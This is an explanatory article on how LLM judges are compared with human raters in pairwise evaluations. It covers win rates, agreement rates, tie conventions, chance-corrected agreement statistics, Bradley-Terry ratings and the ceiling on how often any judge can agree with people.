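# How far LLM judges agree with human preferences, and what a 60 percent win rate means

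## Pairwise comparisons and the numbers they produce

Pairwise comparison is a way of ranking things that have no natural unit of measurement. Developers of large language models (LLMs, the systems behind chatbots) use it to compare models. Two models answer the same prompt, and a rater picks the better answer or declares a tie. Many such verdicts together give a ranking. The rater can be a person or another language model, called an LLM judge. Readers often confuse two percentages calculated from these verdicts, how often a model wins and how often two raters agree.

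### One comparison from prompt to verdict

*Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023), an early study of LLM judges, includes two answers to the question "What are some business etiquette norms when doing business in Japan?" One is from OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and the other is from Vicuna-13B, a small open model. Both answers are lists that cover bowing, business cards, gifts and dining. GPT-3.5 adds a dress code and a few phrases of Japanese, while Vicuna adds that meetings are hierarchical and that visitors should avoid direct eye contact. No answer key could settle which answer is better, and a reasonable reader could defend choosing either.

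Zheng and colleagues recruited 58 people, mostly graduate students, to compare answers to MT-bench, a set of 80 two-turn questions. Each person saw a question and two answers on a screen, without the models' names, and clicked a button to pick the better answer or declare a tie. The researchers instructed them to weigh helpfulness, relevance, accuracy, depth, creativity and detail, to disregard length and order, and to declare ties sparingly. They earned $20 for 20 questions, or around $35 an hour, which implies that they spent a little under two minutes on each question.

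An LLM judge receives nearly the same instructions in a text prompt, followed by the question and the two answers, labelled A and B. It writes a short explanation and ends with a code for A, B or a tie, which a program then counts. On the Japan question the judge, GPT-4, chose GPT-3.5's answer when that came first, and Vicuna's when the researchers reversed the order. This is position bias, a judge's tendency to favour an answer because of its position. To deal with it, Zheng and colleagues asked twice, once in each order. They counted a win only if the same answer won both times, so the Japan comparison is a tie.

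The format has barely changed since. The judge prompt in *WorkFactory* (2026), a paper on training AI agents for professional work, has the same three verdicts but allows a tie only when the two submissions are "genuinely equivalent overall" or the evidence cannot support a preference.

### Why developers use a model as the judge

Mostly because people are slow and cost money. Six models make 15 pairs, so one vote on every pair for both turns of MT-bench's 80 questions already means 2,400 votes, and the number of pairs grows with the square of the number of models. Harder tasks are far worse. In *GDPval* (2025), a benchmark of real professional work, experts needed more than an hour on average for each comparison, so a single pass over its 220 public tasks takes upwards of 220 expert hours. Dev, Paskov and colleagues (2026), in *Simpler Is Better for Autograders*, found that the simplest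 kind of LLM grader cost over a thousand times less than non-expert humans, in time and in money, and in several cases was at least as accurate. (Their graders scored answers one at a time, so the accuracy result does not carry over directly to pairs.)

Ordinary software would be cheaper still, and developers use it when a task has a checkable result, such as whether a program passes its tests. But Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* points out that many conversational tasks have several correct solutions, and that checks written in code fail on valid answers the developers did not foresee. A model can grade free text, but its verdicts vary from run to run, and developers have to calibrate it against human judgments.

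*Chatbot Arena* (Chiang, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) describes a public voting site that asks people which of two answers is better, rather than asking for a score out of ten. The site's builders reasoned that they could not hold thousands of strangers to one grading standard. There is some evidence that comparisons also work better than scores for experts and models. *JudgmentBench* (2026) started from answers of known relative quality and had experts and a model, GPT-5.4, evaluate them both ways. Comparisons recovered the known order better than rubric scores did. They also brought the model's ordering closer to the human one, though still not very close. The average rank correlation was 0.375 with comparisons and 0.200 with rubrics, where 1 means an identical order.

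### Win rate and agreement rate

The win rate is the share of comparisons in which a rater prefers one model to another. The agreement rate is the share of comparisons on which two raters give the same verdict. Here are ten invented votes on a new model and an old one, from a person and two LLM judges, X and Y.

| Prompt | Person | Judge X | Judge Y |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | new | new | old |
| 2 | old | old | new |
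| 3 | new | new | new |
| 4 | new | old | old |
| 5 | old | old | new |
| 6 | new | new | old |
| 7 | new | new | old |
| 8 | old | new | new |
| 9 | new | new | new |
| 10 | old | old | new |
| **Win rate of the new model** | **60%** | **60%** | **60%** |
| **Agreement with the person** | – | **80%** | **20%** |

All three raters put the new model's win rate at 60 percent, but judge X agrees with the person on eight prompts and judge Y on only two (prompts 3 and 9). Two raters who each give the new model six votes out of ten can agree on anything from two prompts to all ten, so matching totals are not evidence that the judges agree with the person on individual prompts. Judge Y's total matches the person's by chance and may not match on another pair of models.

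A judge can also agree with a person on most comparisons and still produce a very different win rate. If the person prefers the new model 60 percent of the time, a judge that always votes for the new model will agree with them 60 percent of the time but produce a win rate of 100 percent. 100 percent agreement is not a realistic target, because people disagree with each other, and that sets a ceiling on how often any judge can agree with them.

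### What happens to ties

Suppose a new model wins 50 comparisons out of 100, ties 20 and loses 30. Its win rate is 50 percent if ties count as failures, 60 percent if each tie counts as half a win, 62.5 percent if ties are dropped, and 70 percent if ties count as successes. All four conventions are defensible, so a "60 percent" reported without its convention is ambiguous. In this example, the choice of convention changes the win rate by up to 20 points. *Joules-to-GDP* (2026), which estimates the economic value that AI systems produce per unit of energy, uses the last convention. It gives full credit to AI work that ties with a human expert's, and calls its measure a "win-tie rate".

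Agreement rates also depend on how ties are counted, by enough to change the conclusion. Zheng and colleagues reported agreement both with and without ties. With ties included, a tie is a third possible verdict, and random guessing among the three matches any given vote a third of the time. With ties excluded, only comparisons in which both raters named a winner count, and random guessing gives 50 percent. On the first turn of MT-bench, with the same human raters and questions, GPT-4 agreed with humans in 66 percent of 1,343 votes by the first method and in 85 percent of 859 votes by the second.

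The change in baseline explains only part of the difference. Agreement of 66 percent is about halfway from random guessing to perfect agreement, and 85 percent is 70 percent of the way. Dropping ties also removes the comparisons where at least one rater could not separate the answers or where GPT-4's verdict changed with their order. Subtracting the second set of votes from the first suggests that GPT-4 and the human gave the same verdict on only about a third of those comparisons.

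The abstract of the 2023 paper reports "over 80% agreement", a figure that excludes ties. OpenAI's *Evaluation best practices* contains nearly the same sentence, with GPT-4.1 in place of GPT-4 and no mention of how ties were handled.

### Agreement beyond chance

Random guessing with equal odds is a crude baseline, since real raters have habits. If two raters both favour the new model most of the time, they will often agree even when neither has read the answers. Cohen's kappa, which the psychologist Jacob Cohen introduced in 1960, corrects for this. It takes the observed agreement $p_o$, works out the agreement $p_e$ that two independent raters with the same habits would reach, and expresses the excess as a share of the most it could have been:

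$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

For the person and judge X in the table, $p_o$ is 0.8. Each votes "new" 60 percent of the time and "old" 40 percent, so by chance they would both vote "new" in 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.36 of cases and both vote "old" in 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.16, which makes $p_e$ 0.52. Kappa is then (0.80 − 0.52) / (1 − 0.52), or 0.58. For judge Y, the same calculation gives −0.67, which means it agrees with the person less often than chance would predict. The judge that always votes "new" gets zero, which seems right because its votes don't depend on what it reads.

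Kappa is lower than raw agreement, sometimes much lower. In *Why Calibrated BM25 Filtering Barely Reduced Context on LongMemEval* (2026), a study of a search filter, a human and an automated grader marked answers right or wrong. They agreed on 92.9 percent of a random sample, for a kappa of 0.805, and on 86.6 percent of a larger packet, for a kappa of 0.657. The six-point drop in agreement lowered kappa by 0.15 because chance alone would have produced roughly 60 percent agreement, leaving a range of only about 40 points. *MKA* (2026), a benchmark for AI agents on professional tasks, reports 96.2 percent observed agreement and 57.6 percent expected by chance, which gives a kappa of 0.911. Its raters were checking objective requirements such as computed values, where high agreement is much easier to get than on questions of taste.

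When one verdict dominates, chance agreement is high, so each disagreement lowers kappa sharply. Two raters who each vote "new" 90 percent of the time and agree on 90 percent of items get a kappa of just 0.44. It therefore helps to see kappa and raw agreement together.

Like kappa, Krippendorff's alpha corrects for chance, but it is calculated from disagreement. It is one minus the ratio of observed disagreement to the disagreement expected by chance, $\alpha = 1 - D_o/D_e$, so 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance level. Its advantage is that it works with any number of raters, with raters who skipped some items, and with graded scales on which small disagreements should count less than large ones. For the person and judge X, alpha is 0.60, slightly above kappa because it includes a correction for small samples. Social scientists commonly require an alpha of at least 0.8 and accept values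 between 0.667 and 0.8 only for tentative conclusions.

### From win rates to ratings

With more than two models, a grid of win rates becomes hard to read, so analysts reduce it to one score per model. The idea goes back to *A Law of Comparative Judgment* (1927), in which the psychologist Louis Thurstone set out to measure such things as the excellence of handwriting. Observers had to choose between two specimens, with no "equal" verdict allowed, and the same observer does not always choose the same one when shown the pair again. Thurstone used this inconsistency to measure how far apart the specimens are. If one wins 99 percent of the time, they are far apart, and if it wins 55 percent, they are close. The apparent quality of a specimen varies from one look to the next, and he defined his scale as the one on which that variation forms a bell curve. In the simplest version of his law, a 60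 percent share puts two specimens 0.36 standard deviations apart, which is about a third of the typical variation in how good either one seems.

The version in general use today replaces the bell curve with a logistic curve, which has a similar shape and is easier to compute with. Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published it in 1952, and *A Statistical Framework for Ranking LLM-Based Chatbots* (2024) traces it further back, to a 1929 paper by Ernst Zermelo. Each model has a positive strength, and the chance that one beats another is its own strength divided by the sum of the two. On the scale familiar from chess ratings, this becomes

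$$\text{win rate} = \frac{1}{1 + 10^{-d/400}}$$

where $d$ is the difference between the two models' Bradley-Terry ratings. To go from a win rate $p$ to a difference, turn the formula around: $d = 400 \log_{10}\left(p/(1-p)\right)$. A win rate of 60 percent means odds of 1.5 to 1. The logarithm of 1.5 is 0.176, and 400 times that is 70. So a model that wins 60 percent of its comparisons sits about 70 points above its opponent.

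| Rating difference | Odds of winning | Win rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 to 1 | 50% |
| 35 | 1.2 to 1 | 55% |
| 70 | 1.5 to 1 | 60% |
| 100 | 1.8 to 1 | 64% |
| 191 | 3 to 1 | 75% |
| 400 | 10 to 1 | 91% |

Only differences between scores matter, because adding 500 points to every model's score would leave the predictions unchanged. Analysts can therefore choose any reference score. *Remote Labor Index* (2025), a test of AI on freelance projects, sets its human baseline at 1,000. Differences also add up. If each of two successive models beats its predecessor 60 percent of the time, the formula puts the newest model 140 points above the oldest and predicts that it would win 69 percent of their comparisons, even if nobody has compared the two directly.

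In practice, analysts fit all the ratings at once, choosing the scores whose predicted win rates come closest to the recorded votes. The votes are a sample, so each rating has a margin of error. In *WorkFactory*, for example, the two best models the researchers trained scored 1612 (95 percent interval 1594 to 1631) and 1565 (1539 to 1589). The 47-point gap corresponds to a 57 percent win rate for the higher-rated model, and the two intervals are only five points apart.

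The standard Bradley-Terry model doesn't account for ties. *SciArena* (2025) and *GenAI Arena* (2024), two voting platforms, work around this by counting every vote twice and assigning half of the tied votes to each side, so a tie counts as half a win. This brings ratings closer together than leaving ties out. For example, a model with 50 wins, 20 ties and 30 losses leads by 70 rating points when ties count as half a win and by 89 when they are left out.

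## What arithmetic says about unanimity, agreement and the ceiling

The preference share, written p, is the fraction of a population that would prefer the first of two answers. If 80 percent of people would choose the new model's answer to a prompt over the old model's, p is 0.8 for that prompt. Liu, Long and colleagues (2025) define preferences the same way in *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences*. Once we know p for every prompt, we can use simple arithmetic to calculate the win rate, how often two people agree, how often a panel is unanimous, and the highest agreement any judge could reach.

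The arithmetic assumes that each rater is a random draw from one population, that raters vote independently, and that nobody declares a tie. Why people split does not matter. A p of 0.8 could mean that four in five people firmly prefer the new answer, or that everyone wavers, as Thurstone's observers did with handwriting, and would pick it four times out of five.

### Four quantities from one number

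The win rate is the average of p over all prompts. For human-human agreement, take a prompt with p = 0.8 and two people at random. Both choose the new answer with probability 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64, and both choose the old one with probability 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04, so they agree 68 percent of the time. Over a whole set of prompts, human-human agreement is

$$A = \text{average of } \left[p^2 + (1-p)^2\right]$$

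The same reasoning gives the chance that n raters are unanimous, which is $p^n + (1-p)^n$.

Now put a judge in place of one of the two people. The judge has to name one answer without knowing whose vote it will face. If it names the new answer it matches 80 percent of people, and if it names the old one it matches 20 percent. Its best policy is always to name the answer that most people prefer, so the agreement ceiling is

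$$C = \text{average of the larger of } p \text{ and } 1-p$$

A judge would not raise its agreement with people by mixing its verdicts. If it chose the new answer 80 percent of the time and the old one 20 percent, as people do, it would agree with a random person only 68 percent of the time, the same rate at which two random people agree.

Statisticians call the shortfall, 1 − C, the Bayes error. It is the lowest error rate any classifier can reach on the data, and it equals the average across items of the smaller of the two shares (Ushio, Ishida and Sugiyama, 2025, *Practical estimation of the optimal classification error with soft labels and calibration*). Calderon, Reichart and Dror (2025) prove a similar result for an actual panel in *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge*. They leave out one member at a time and compare how well the judge and that member agree with the rest.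 A judge that picks the panel's majority choice on every item never agrees less well with the rest than the member left out.

| Preference share p | Two people agree | Agreement ceiling | Three raters unanimous | Five raters unanimous |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 50% | 50% | 25% | 6% |
| 0.6 | 52% | 60% | 28% | 9% |
| 0.7 | 58% | 70% | 37% | 17% |
| 0.8 | 68% | 80% | 52% | 33% |
| 0.9 | 82% | 90% | 73% | 59% |
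| 0.99 | 98% | 99% | 97% | 95% |

Even when 80 percent of people prefer the same answer, three raters are unanimous only about half the time, and five raters about a third of the time. For five raters to be unanimous 95 percent of the time, 99 percent of people have to prefer the same answer. A split panel is therefore weak evidence that the two answers are equally good.

In a panel of three, either all three members agree or exactly one of the three possible pairs does. Whatever the mix of prompts, the share of unanimous panels is therefore (3A − 1)/2, where A is the rate at which two members agree. If two people agree 81 percent of the time, about 72 percent of three-person panels will be unanimous.

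### Three ways to win 60 percent of comparisons

A win rate of 60 percent is an average, and very different sets of prompts can produce it. Here are three.

| Prompts | Win rate | Human-human agreement | Agreement ceiling | Three raters unanimous |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every prompt splits 60/40 for the new model | 60% | 52% | 60% | 28% |
| Everyone prefers the new model on 60% of prompts and the old one on the other 40% | 60% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
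| p is 0.9 on half the prompts and 0.3 on the other half | 60% | 70% | 80% | 55% |

If every prompt splits 60/40, people slightly prefer the new model on every prompt, and two people agree only 52 percent of the time. No judge, however capable, can match individual preferences more than 60 percent of the time. If people are unanimous on each prompt, the new model is clearly better at some things and worse at others, and a judge that scores below 100 percent is making mistakes. Someone choosing between the models would also want to know which case applies, because with unanimous prompts they could send each kind of task to the model that handles it better, whereas with 60/40 splits throughout, knowing the prompt wouldn't help them choose.

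A Bradley-Terry rating can't tell these sets apart, since all three put the new model 70 points ahead. What separates them is how much p varies from prompt to prompt. Writing w for the win rate, a little algebra gives

$$A = w^2 + (1-w)^2 + 2\,\text{Var}(p)$$

where Var(p) is the variance of p across prompts. At a win rate of 60 percent the first two terms come to 0.52. The variance is zero when every prompt splits alike, 0.09 in the 0.9-and-0.3 mixture and 0.24 with unanimous prompts, which gives the 52, 70 and 100 percent in the table. So a 60 percent win rate is compatible with any level of human-human agreement from 52 percent up. A lopsided win rate tells you more. At 90 percent, two people must agree at least 82 percent of the time.

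### How far the ceiling can rise above human-human agreement

A model can agree with people more often than they agree with each other, and the formulas show by how much. Human-human agreement is therefore not the upper limit that researchers often take it to be.

Let x be the distance of p from one half, so x runs from 0 for an even split to 0.5 for a unanimous prompt. For a single prompt, human-human agreement is then $\tfrac12 + 2x^2$ and the ceiling is $\tfrac12 + x$. Since x is never more than one half, $2x^2$ is never more than x, and the ceiling is at least as high as human-human agreement on every prompt and therefore on average. For the upper limit, note that the square of an average never exceeds the average of the squares. The average of x is C − ½ and the average of x² is (A − ½)/2, so $(C-\tfrac12)^2 \le (A-\tfrac12)/2$. Together these give

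$$A \;\le\; C \;\le\; \tfrac12 + \sqrt{\frac{A-\tfrac12}{2}}$$

With A at 81 percent, the figure Zheng and colleagues reported for humans on MT-bench with ties excluded, the ceiling lies between 81 and 89 percent. It is 81 percent if 62 percent of prompts are unanimous and the rest are coin flips, because on both kinds a judge can't match a person's choice more often than another person would. It is 89 percent if every prompt splits 89 to 11. Real sets of prompts will usually fall between these cases, and A alone doesn't determine where.

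When agreement is lower, the range is wider in relative terms. If two people agree 60 percent of the time, 10 points better than chance, the ceiling can be as high as 72 percent, or 22 points better than chance.

A judge gets this advantage from consistency. When two people disagree, either person's quirks could be the cause. A judge that always picks the popular answer has no quirks of its own, so only the person's quirks can cause a disagreement between them.

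Richie, Grover and Tsui (2022), in *Inter-annotator agreement is not the ceiling of machine learning performance*, showed this by simulation. Two simulated annotators gave yes-or-no labels, each saying yes with a probability that depended on one property of the item. Each labelled half of 1,000 training items, and both labelled all 100 test items. The annotators agreed with each other at an F1 score of 0.58, while a simple statistical model trained on their labels agreed with them at 0.67. F1 is a common accuracy measure, and with labels this balanced it is close to the plain agreement rate. The formulas above give almost the same numbers for this set-up, with A at 59 percent and C at 67.5 percent.

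The model kept its advantage under considerably more realistic conditions, including annotators with different thresholds for saying yes, but lost it when the annotators relied heavily on a second property that the model had no access to. A judge's consistency helps only if the judge can tell which answer people prefer. Richie and colleagues also cite an earlier count of 20 real systems, across six papers, that agreed with human annotators more than the annotators agreed with each other.

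A looser upper limit needs fewer assumptions. *Humanly Certifying Superhuman Classifiers* (Xu, Walder and Xu, 2021) gives a limit on the average annotator's accuracy when each item has a correct label that nobody can observe. Two annotators who are both right must agree, so agreement is at least as common as both being right. If one annotator being right doesn't make another less likely to be right, the average annotator's accuracy is at most the square root of A. (Strictly, the paper's formula also counts each annotator's agreement with themselves, which matters less as the panel grows.) Taking the majority's favourite as the correct label turns this into a limit on C. At 81 percent agreement, the looser limit is 90 percent and the tighter one is 89. At 52 percent agreement, they are 72 and 60 percent. They differ because, with only two possible verdicts, two annotators who are both wrong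 must also agree, and the looser limit leaves out those cases.

### What changes when votes are pooled

Many studies combine several votes into a pooled label and measure the judge against that. Pooling raises the ceiling. Suppose p is 0.7 on every prompt. A single vote goes to the favourite 70 percent of the time, but a majority of three picks it 78 percent of the time, since $0.7^3 + 3 \times 0.7^2 \times 0.3 = 0.784$. With five votes it is 84 percent, and with enough votes it approaches 100. A judge that always names the favourite therefore scores 70, 78 or 84 percent against the same population, depending only on the number of votes per label. Pooling doesn't raise the ceiling on a prompt that splits exactly evenly, because the majority is equally likely to favour either answer however many people vote.

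An ordinary person's agreement rate rises less than the judge's when each is compared with a majority instead of one person. With p at 0.7, one person agrees with another 58 percent of the time and with a majority of three others 61 percent of the time. The judge's lead over a person therefore grows from 12 points to 17, even though the judge is the same.

It is misleading to compare a judge's agreement with a majority to the agreement between two individuals. *STATe-of-Thoughts* (2026) had people and an LLM judge compare arguments for persuasiveness. Two people agreed 56.0 percent of the time, and the judge agreed with the human majority 72.0 percent of the time, which the paper describes as substantially above the human baseline. But the majority held an average of 65.2 percent of the votes, so no judge could have matched individual votes much more often than that. Some of the judge's 16-point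 lead comes from scoring it against the majority instead of against individuals. The paper also makes a fairer comparison, which removes one person at a time and scores both that person and the judge against everyone left. The judge did at least as well as the person in 84.1 percent of these comparisons.

*Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026) measures the effect of pooling directly. With the texts, instructions and model outputs held fixed, replacing individual human coders with their majority vote raised agreement between models and humans by an average of 0.08 on Krippendorff's alpha. Taking a majority vote of several models and leaving the humans unpooled raised it by 0.07, so pooling also removes quirks of individual models.

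### Estimating the ceiling from a few votes

Researchers don't observe p, only a handful of votes per prompt. Estimating the ceiling by averaging the majority's share of the votes on each prompt gives a number that is too high. Three votes must split 3–0 or 2–1, so the majority always has at least two-thirds. On prompts where the population is evenly divided, the majority's share of three votes averages 75 percent, although the true ceiling is 50 percent.

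| True ceiling | Average majority share among three votes |
|---|---|
| 50% | 75% |
| 60% | 76% |
| 80% | 84% |
| 90% | 91% |

The error is largest on prompts where preferences are nearly even, which are common when two models are about equally good. Ushio and colleagues show that the error shrinks in inverse proportion to the number of votes when preferences are clear, but only to the square root of the number of votes when they are nearly even. Halving the error on these close prompts therefore takes four times as many votes.

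More elaborate estimators can correct for this, but their results differ. *Bias-Corrected Ceilings of Emotion Predictability from Human Label Variation* (Inoshita, 2026) applied several to a large collection of emotion-labeled texts, with about 3.4 annotators per text. With seven possible emotions, the estimated ceiling ranged from 61 to 74 percent depending on the method. The estimated share of one classifier's errors that no model could have avoided ranged from 38 percent to an impossible 103 percent, so the same classifier could seem to have plenty of room for improvement or none.

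Human-human agreement, A, doesn't have this problem, because the fraction of rater pairs who agree is an unbiased estimate of it even with only two votes per prompt. This makes the upper limit on C useful in practice, since researchers can measure A well and use it to find a range for C, which they can't measure well.

### The judge that always names the stronger model

A judge that always votes for the new model, without reading the answers, agrees with a random person at a rate equal to the new model's win rate. If the new model wins 90 percent of comparisons, this judge agrees with people 90 percent of the time.

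High agreement on lopsided pairs is therefore weak evidence that a judge is good. A better measure is how far its agreement exceeds the stronger model's win rate, though the room for improvement depends on the prompts. In the three examples with a 60 percent win rate, a judge that always picks the stronger model is at the ceiling if every prompt splits 60/40. It is 20 percentage points below the ceiling with the mixture of 0.9 and 0.3, and 40 points below with unanimous prompts.

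Calderon and colleagues found the same problem with ratings. In one of their examples, 89 percent of the labels are a 5, so a judge that always answers 5 is 89 percent accurate. It would also pass the statistical test they propose for deciding whether a judge can replace human annotators, because it ties with the humans on nearly every item. They therefore weight items so that the rare labels count for as much in total as the common one.

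With just one pair of models, Cohen's kappa is zero for a judge that always picks the stronger model. Kappa can be high for the same judge when a benchmark shuffles which model's answer comes first and calculates kappa on the verdicts "first" and "second". Suppose people prefer the stronger model 85 percent of the time in every pairing. A judge that recognised the stronger model by its style, and always voted for it, would agree with people 85 percent of the time. The judge's votes and the human votes would each be evenly divided between "first" and "second", so chance agreement would be 50 percent and kappa a respectable 0.70. Calculating agreement separately for each pair of models, and comparing it with that pair's win rate, would show that the judge had contributed nothing beyond the ranking.

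### The ceiling for correlations

When raters give scores, researchers usually report the correlation between the judge's scores and the panel's average, which has a similar ceiling. Cumlin (2026), in *Rho-Perfect*, imagines a perfect predictor that gives every item the mean score the whole population would give it. The panel's average for an item is that mean plus noise that depends on who happened to be on the panel. The predictor cannot match this noise, so its correlation with the panel's averages is the square root of the share of their variance that is not noise.

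That share is the panel's reliability, R. It is also the correlation to expect between the averages of two similar panels that rate the same items, since the differences between items are all that the two have in common. So

$$\text{highest possible correlation} = \sqrt{R}$$

As with votes, a judge can match a panel more closely than another panel would. If two panels correlate at 0.64, a perfect judge would correlate with either of them at 0.80. Cumlin tested the formula by splitting the raters of existing datasets in half. On a set of speech clips with eight ratings each, it predicted a correlation of 0.798 between the halves, and the actual correlation was 0.801. The worst match was on another speech dataset, where it predicted 0.258 and the actual correlation was 0.297.

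*Bounds on Agreement between Subjective and Objective Measurements* (Pieper and Voran, 2026) independently derives the same ceiling for ratings of audio and video quality. There, the noise is the variance of individual votes divided by the number of votes per item, so the ceiling rises with more votes. If single votes on one item vary as much as true quality varies between items, the ceiling is 0.71 with one vote per item, 0.87 with three and 0.95 with ten.

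A low correlation is easier to interpret when the ceiling is known. Cumlin examined an automatic speech-quality model whose scores correlated at 0.873 with human ratings overall, against a ceiling of 0.954. On clips with bursts of distortion, the correlation fell to 0.392 and the ceiling to 0.701. Noisy ratings therefore account for some of the drop, but the model was also much further below the ceiling on these clips than it was overall.

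The formula also works for votes, if a vote for the new model counts as 1 and a vote for the old model as 0. For single votes, the mixture of 0.9 and 0.3 has a reliability of 0.375, which gives a correlation ceiling of 0.61. When every prompt splits 60/40, the agreement ceiling is 60 percent but the correlation ceiling is zero, because p doesn't vary between prompts and there are no differences for a judge to predict.

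### Majorities that go in a circle

Three answers introduce a complication that you can't see in any single pair. Suppose three voters rank answers J, K and L like this:

| Voter | Best | Middle | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | J | K | L |
| 2 | K | L | J |
| 3 | L | J | K |

Voters 1 and 3 prefer J to K, voters 1 and 2 prefer K to L, and voters 2 and 3 prefer L to J. Each answer beats one rival by two votes to one and loses to the other by the same margin. Each voter ranks the answers consistently, but the majority's preferences form a loop, which social scientists call a Condorcet cycle.

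The formulas for A and C still hold, because they deal with one pair at a time, but ratings cannot reproduce all three win rates. A win rate of two-thirds corresponds to a lead of 120 Bradley-Terry points. If J is 120 points above K and K is 120 above L, J should beat L 80 percent of the time, but it wins only 33 percent. When fitted to all three results, the model gives the answers equal scores and predicts 50 percent for every pair. Liu and colleagues prove that, setting aside exact ties, scores that put the majority's choice higher in every pair exist if and only if there is no cycle, whatever model produces them.

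How often cycles occur depends on how much raters' preferences vary. Liu and colleagues simulated random divisions of raters among the six possible rankings of three answers, and about 6 percent produced a cycle. They also prove that the chance of at least one cycle approaches 100 percent as the number of answers grows, assuming that raters draw their rankings independently and that no answer is overwhelmingly better than the rest. A single cycle of three answers is enough to satisfy the theorem, so most of a ranking could still be sound.

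The voters can also be three kinds of prompt, so one person with perfectly consistent tastes can produce a cycle between models if J is best at coding, K at poetry and L at translation, and the other rankings are as in the table. In *Beyond Arrow* (2026), the voters are measurements such as accuracy, running time and output length. The paper finds at least one cycle among models in 51 of the 57 subjects in MMLU, a multiple-choice exam. It searched every trio of measurements and counted a subject if any trio gave a cycle, so cycles are easy to find but not necessarily common. *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (2026) finds something similar within a single language model, whose repeated choices can form cycles that look incoherent. The paper explains these choices as a mixture of several orderings, each consistent in itself.

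### Where the assumptions fail

The easiest correction is to allow ties. With three verdicts, A becomes the sum of the three squared shares and C becomes the largest share. If 50 percent of people prefer the new answer, 30 percent prefer the old one and 20 percent call it a tie, two people agree 38 percent of the time and the ceiling is 50 percent. C still cannot exceed the square root of A, but the tighter upper limit no longer applies.

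A population made up of distinct groups is harder to deal with. Suppose 70 percent of raters always prefer the new answer and 30 percent always prefer the old one. The ceiling is 70 percent for a judge that isn't told which group each rater belongs to, but a judge that is told could agree with everyone. A judge that always picks the old answer scores 30 percent overall, even though it represents the smaller group perfectly. *AltRA-Test* (2026), which proposes a test of whether an LLM can stand in for human annotators, simulates two such groups. A model that followed the larger group passed at high rates, while one that followed the smaller group rarely passed when the larger group dominated the pool.

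A reliability figure also can't show that two panels differ. *Agreement With Humans Is Not a Property of the Judge* (Narayanan, 2026) compared a judge's scores for 1,600 summaries with ratings from three experts and from five crowdworkers. The average correlation was 0.55 with the experts and 0.04 with the crowdworkers, though both panels were reliable enough to put the ceiling near 0.9. The experts' average ratings predicted the crowdworkers' ratings no better than the judge did, so the experts also fell far short of the ceiling calculated from the crowdworkers' ratings.

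Raters are not always independent, either. The experts in that dataset scored the summaries twice, and the second time they could see one another's earlier scores. Their agreement, measured by Krippendorff's alpha, rose from 0.41 to 0.71. A ceiling calculated from the second round would be much higher, even though the raters and summaries were the same.

Some disagreement is error. Suppose everyone would prefer the new answer after a careful reading, but one vote in ten is a slip. Then p is 0.9, two people agree 82 percent of the time, and the ceiling is 90 percent. More careful raters would raise that ceiling. Inoshita warns that counting all disagreement as real ambiguity makes a model seem closer to its limit than it is.

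Inoshita also defines p for a particular population, set of instructions and context, so changing any of them can change the ceiling. Ushio and colleagues give an example from image recognition. The original labels for one well-known set of photographs effectively describe the full-size pictures, but a later project shrank each picture to 32 by 32 pixels before collecting about 50 votes on it. The small pictures were harder to make out, and people disagreed more. The ceiling calculated from those votes is lower than the accuracy a model had already achieved on the original labels.

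## How often people agree with one another

Two people who compare the same pair of chatbot answers typically agree between 55 and 80 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for random guessing. The figure depends on the task, how close the answers are, and how the researchers chose and trained the raters. When people check an answer against a written rule instead, they agree nearly 90 percent of the time.

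### Labellers in early work on human feedback

Some of the best-known figures on how often people agree come from work on training models rather than ranking them. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare pairs of answers, a reward model learns to predict their choices, and a language model learns to write answers that the reward model scores highly.

Stiennon and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, had contractors compare two summaries of the same Reddit post. They trained the contractors, kept those who were fast enough and agreed with the researchers often enough, and left out comparisons in which either rater was indifferent. Two contractors agreed 72 percent of the time on the training data and 73 percent (plus or minus 2) in the main evaluation. On one set of comparisons, the researchers, who had drafted the instructions, also agreed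 with each other 73 percent of the time (plus or minus 4), and they agreed with the contractors 77 percent of the time (plus or minus 2).

Stiennon and colleagues also found that replacing one labeller's vote with the most common vote of three raised agreement with the researchers from 72 to 77 percent. This helps to locate the agreement ceiling, which could be anywhere from 72 to 83 percent if two people agree 72 percent of the time. A ceiling of 72 percent would mean that every comparison was either unanimous or a coin flip, and then pooling three votes would not have raised agreement at all. If every comparison split 83 to 17, pooling would have raised it to 78 percent. The actual 77 percent is much closer to that, so most comparisons probably had a clear favourite that a sizeable minority rejected, and the ceiling was probably a little above 80 percent. (This treats researchers and labellers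 as one population and ignores sampling error.)

*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang et al., 2022) introduced InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT. About 40 contractors ranked four to nine answers to each prompt, on tasks ranging from brainstorming to summarising, so each ranking gave 6 to 36 pairwise comparisons. These labellers agreed with each other 72.6 percent of the time (plus or minus 1.5). A separate group, hired without a screening test, agreed more often, at 77.3 percent (plus or minus 1.3). The test measured sensitivity to different groups' preferences and skill at spotting harmful text, neither of which necessarily makes people agree. The unscreened group also produced no training data, so it may have judged easier pairs.

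*Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai and colleagues, 2022) reports a lower figure, about 63 percent, for agreement between Anthropic researchers and crowdworkers. The crowdworkers held open-ended conversations with a model and chose between two replies at each turn. Bai and colleagues selected them for their writing quality and did not filter them by agreement, whereas Stiennon and colleagues dismissed their lowest-performing labellers. The two replies could also come from the same model, which tends to make them harder to tell apart.

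### More recent panels

*HREF* (2024), a benchmark for following instructions, collected four votes on each pair of answers. Its 16 raters came from a pool of 50 candidates and had passed a test on pairs with an obvious winner. The held-out human baseline, which measures each person's agreement with the other three, was 67 percent overall and ranged from 59.5 to 74.3 percent across 11 kinds of task.

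Agreement was lower still in *STATe-of-Thoughts*, the study of persuasive arguments, where two people agreed 56.0 percent of the time. The same language model wrote all the arguments, which supported a ban on single-use plastics. The 288 participants each judged 10 of the 50 pairs and could not declare a tie. Each pair therefore received about 58 votes, enough to estimate the agreement ceiling directly. The majority's share of the votes averaged 65.2 percent, which overestimates the ceiling by at most about five points.

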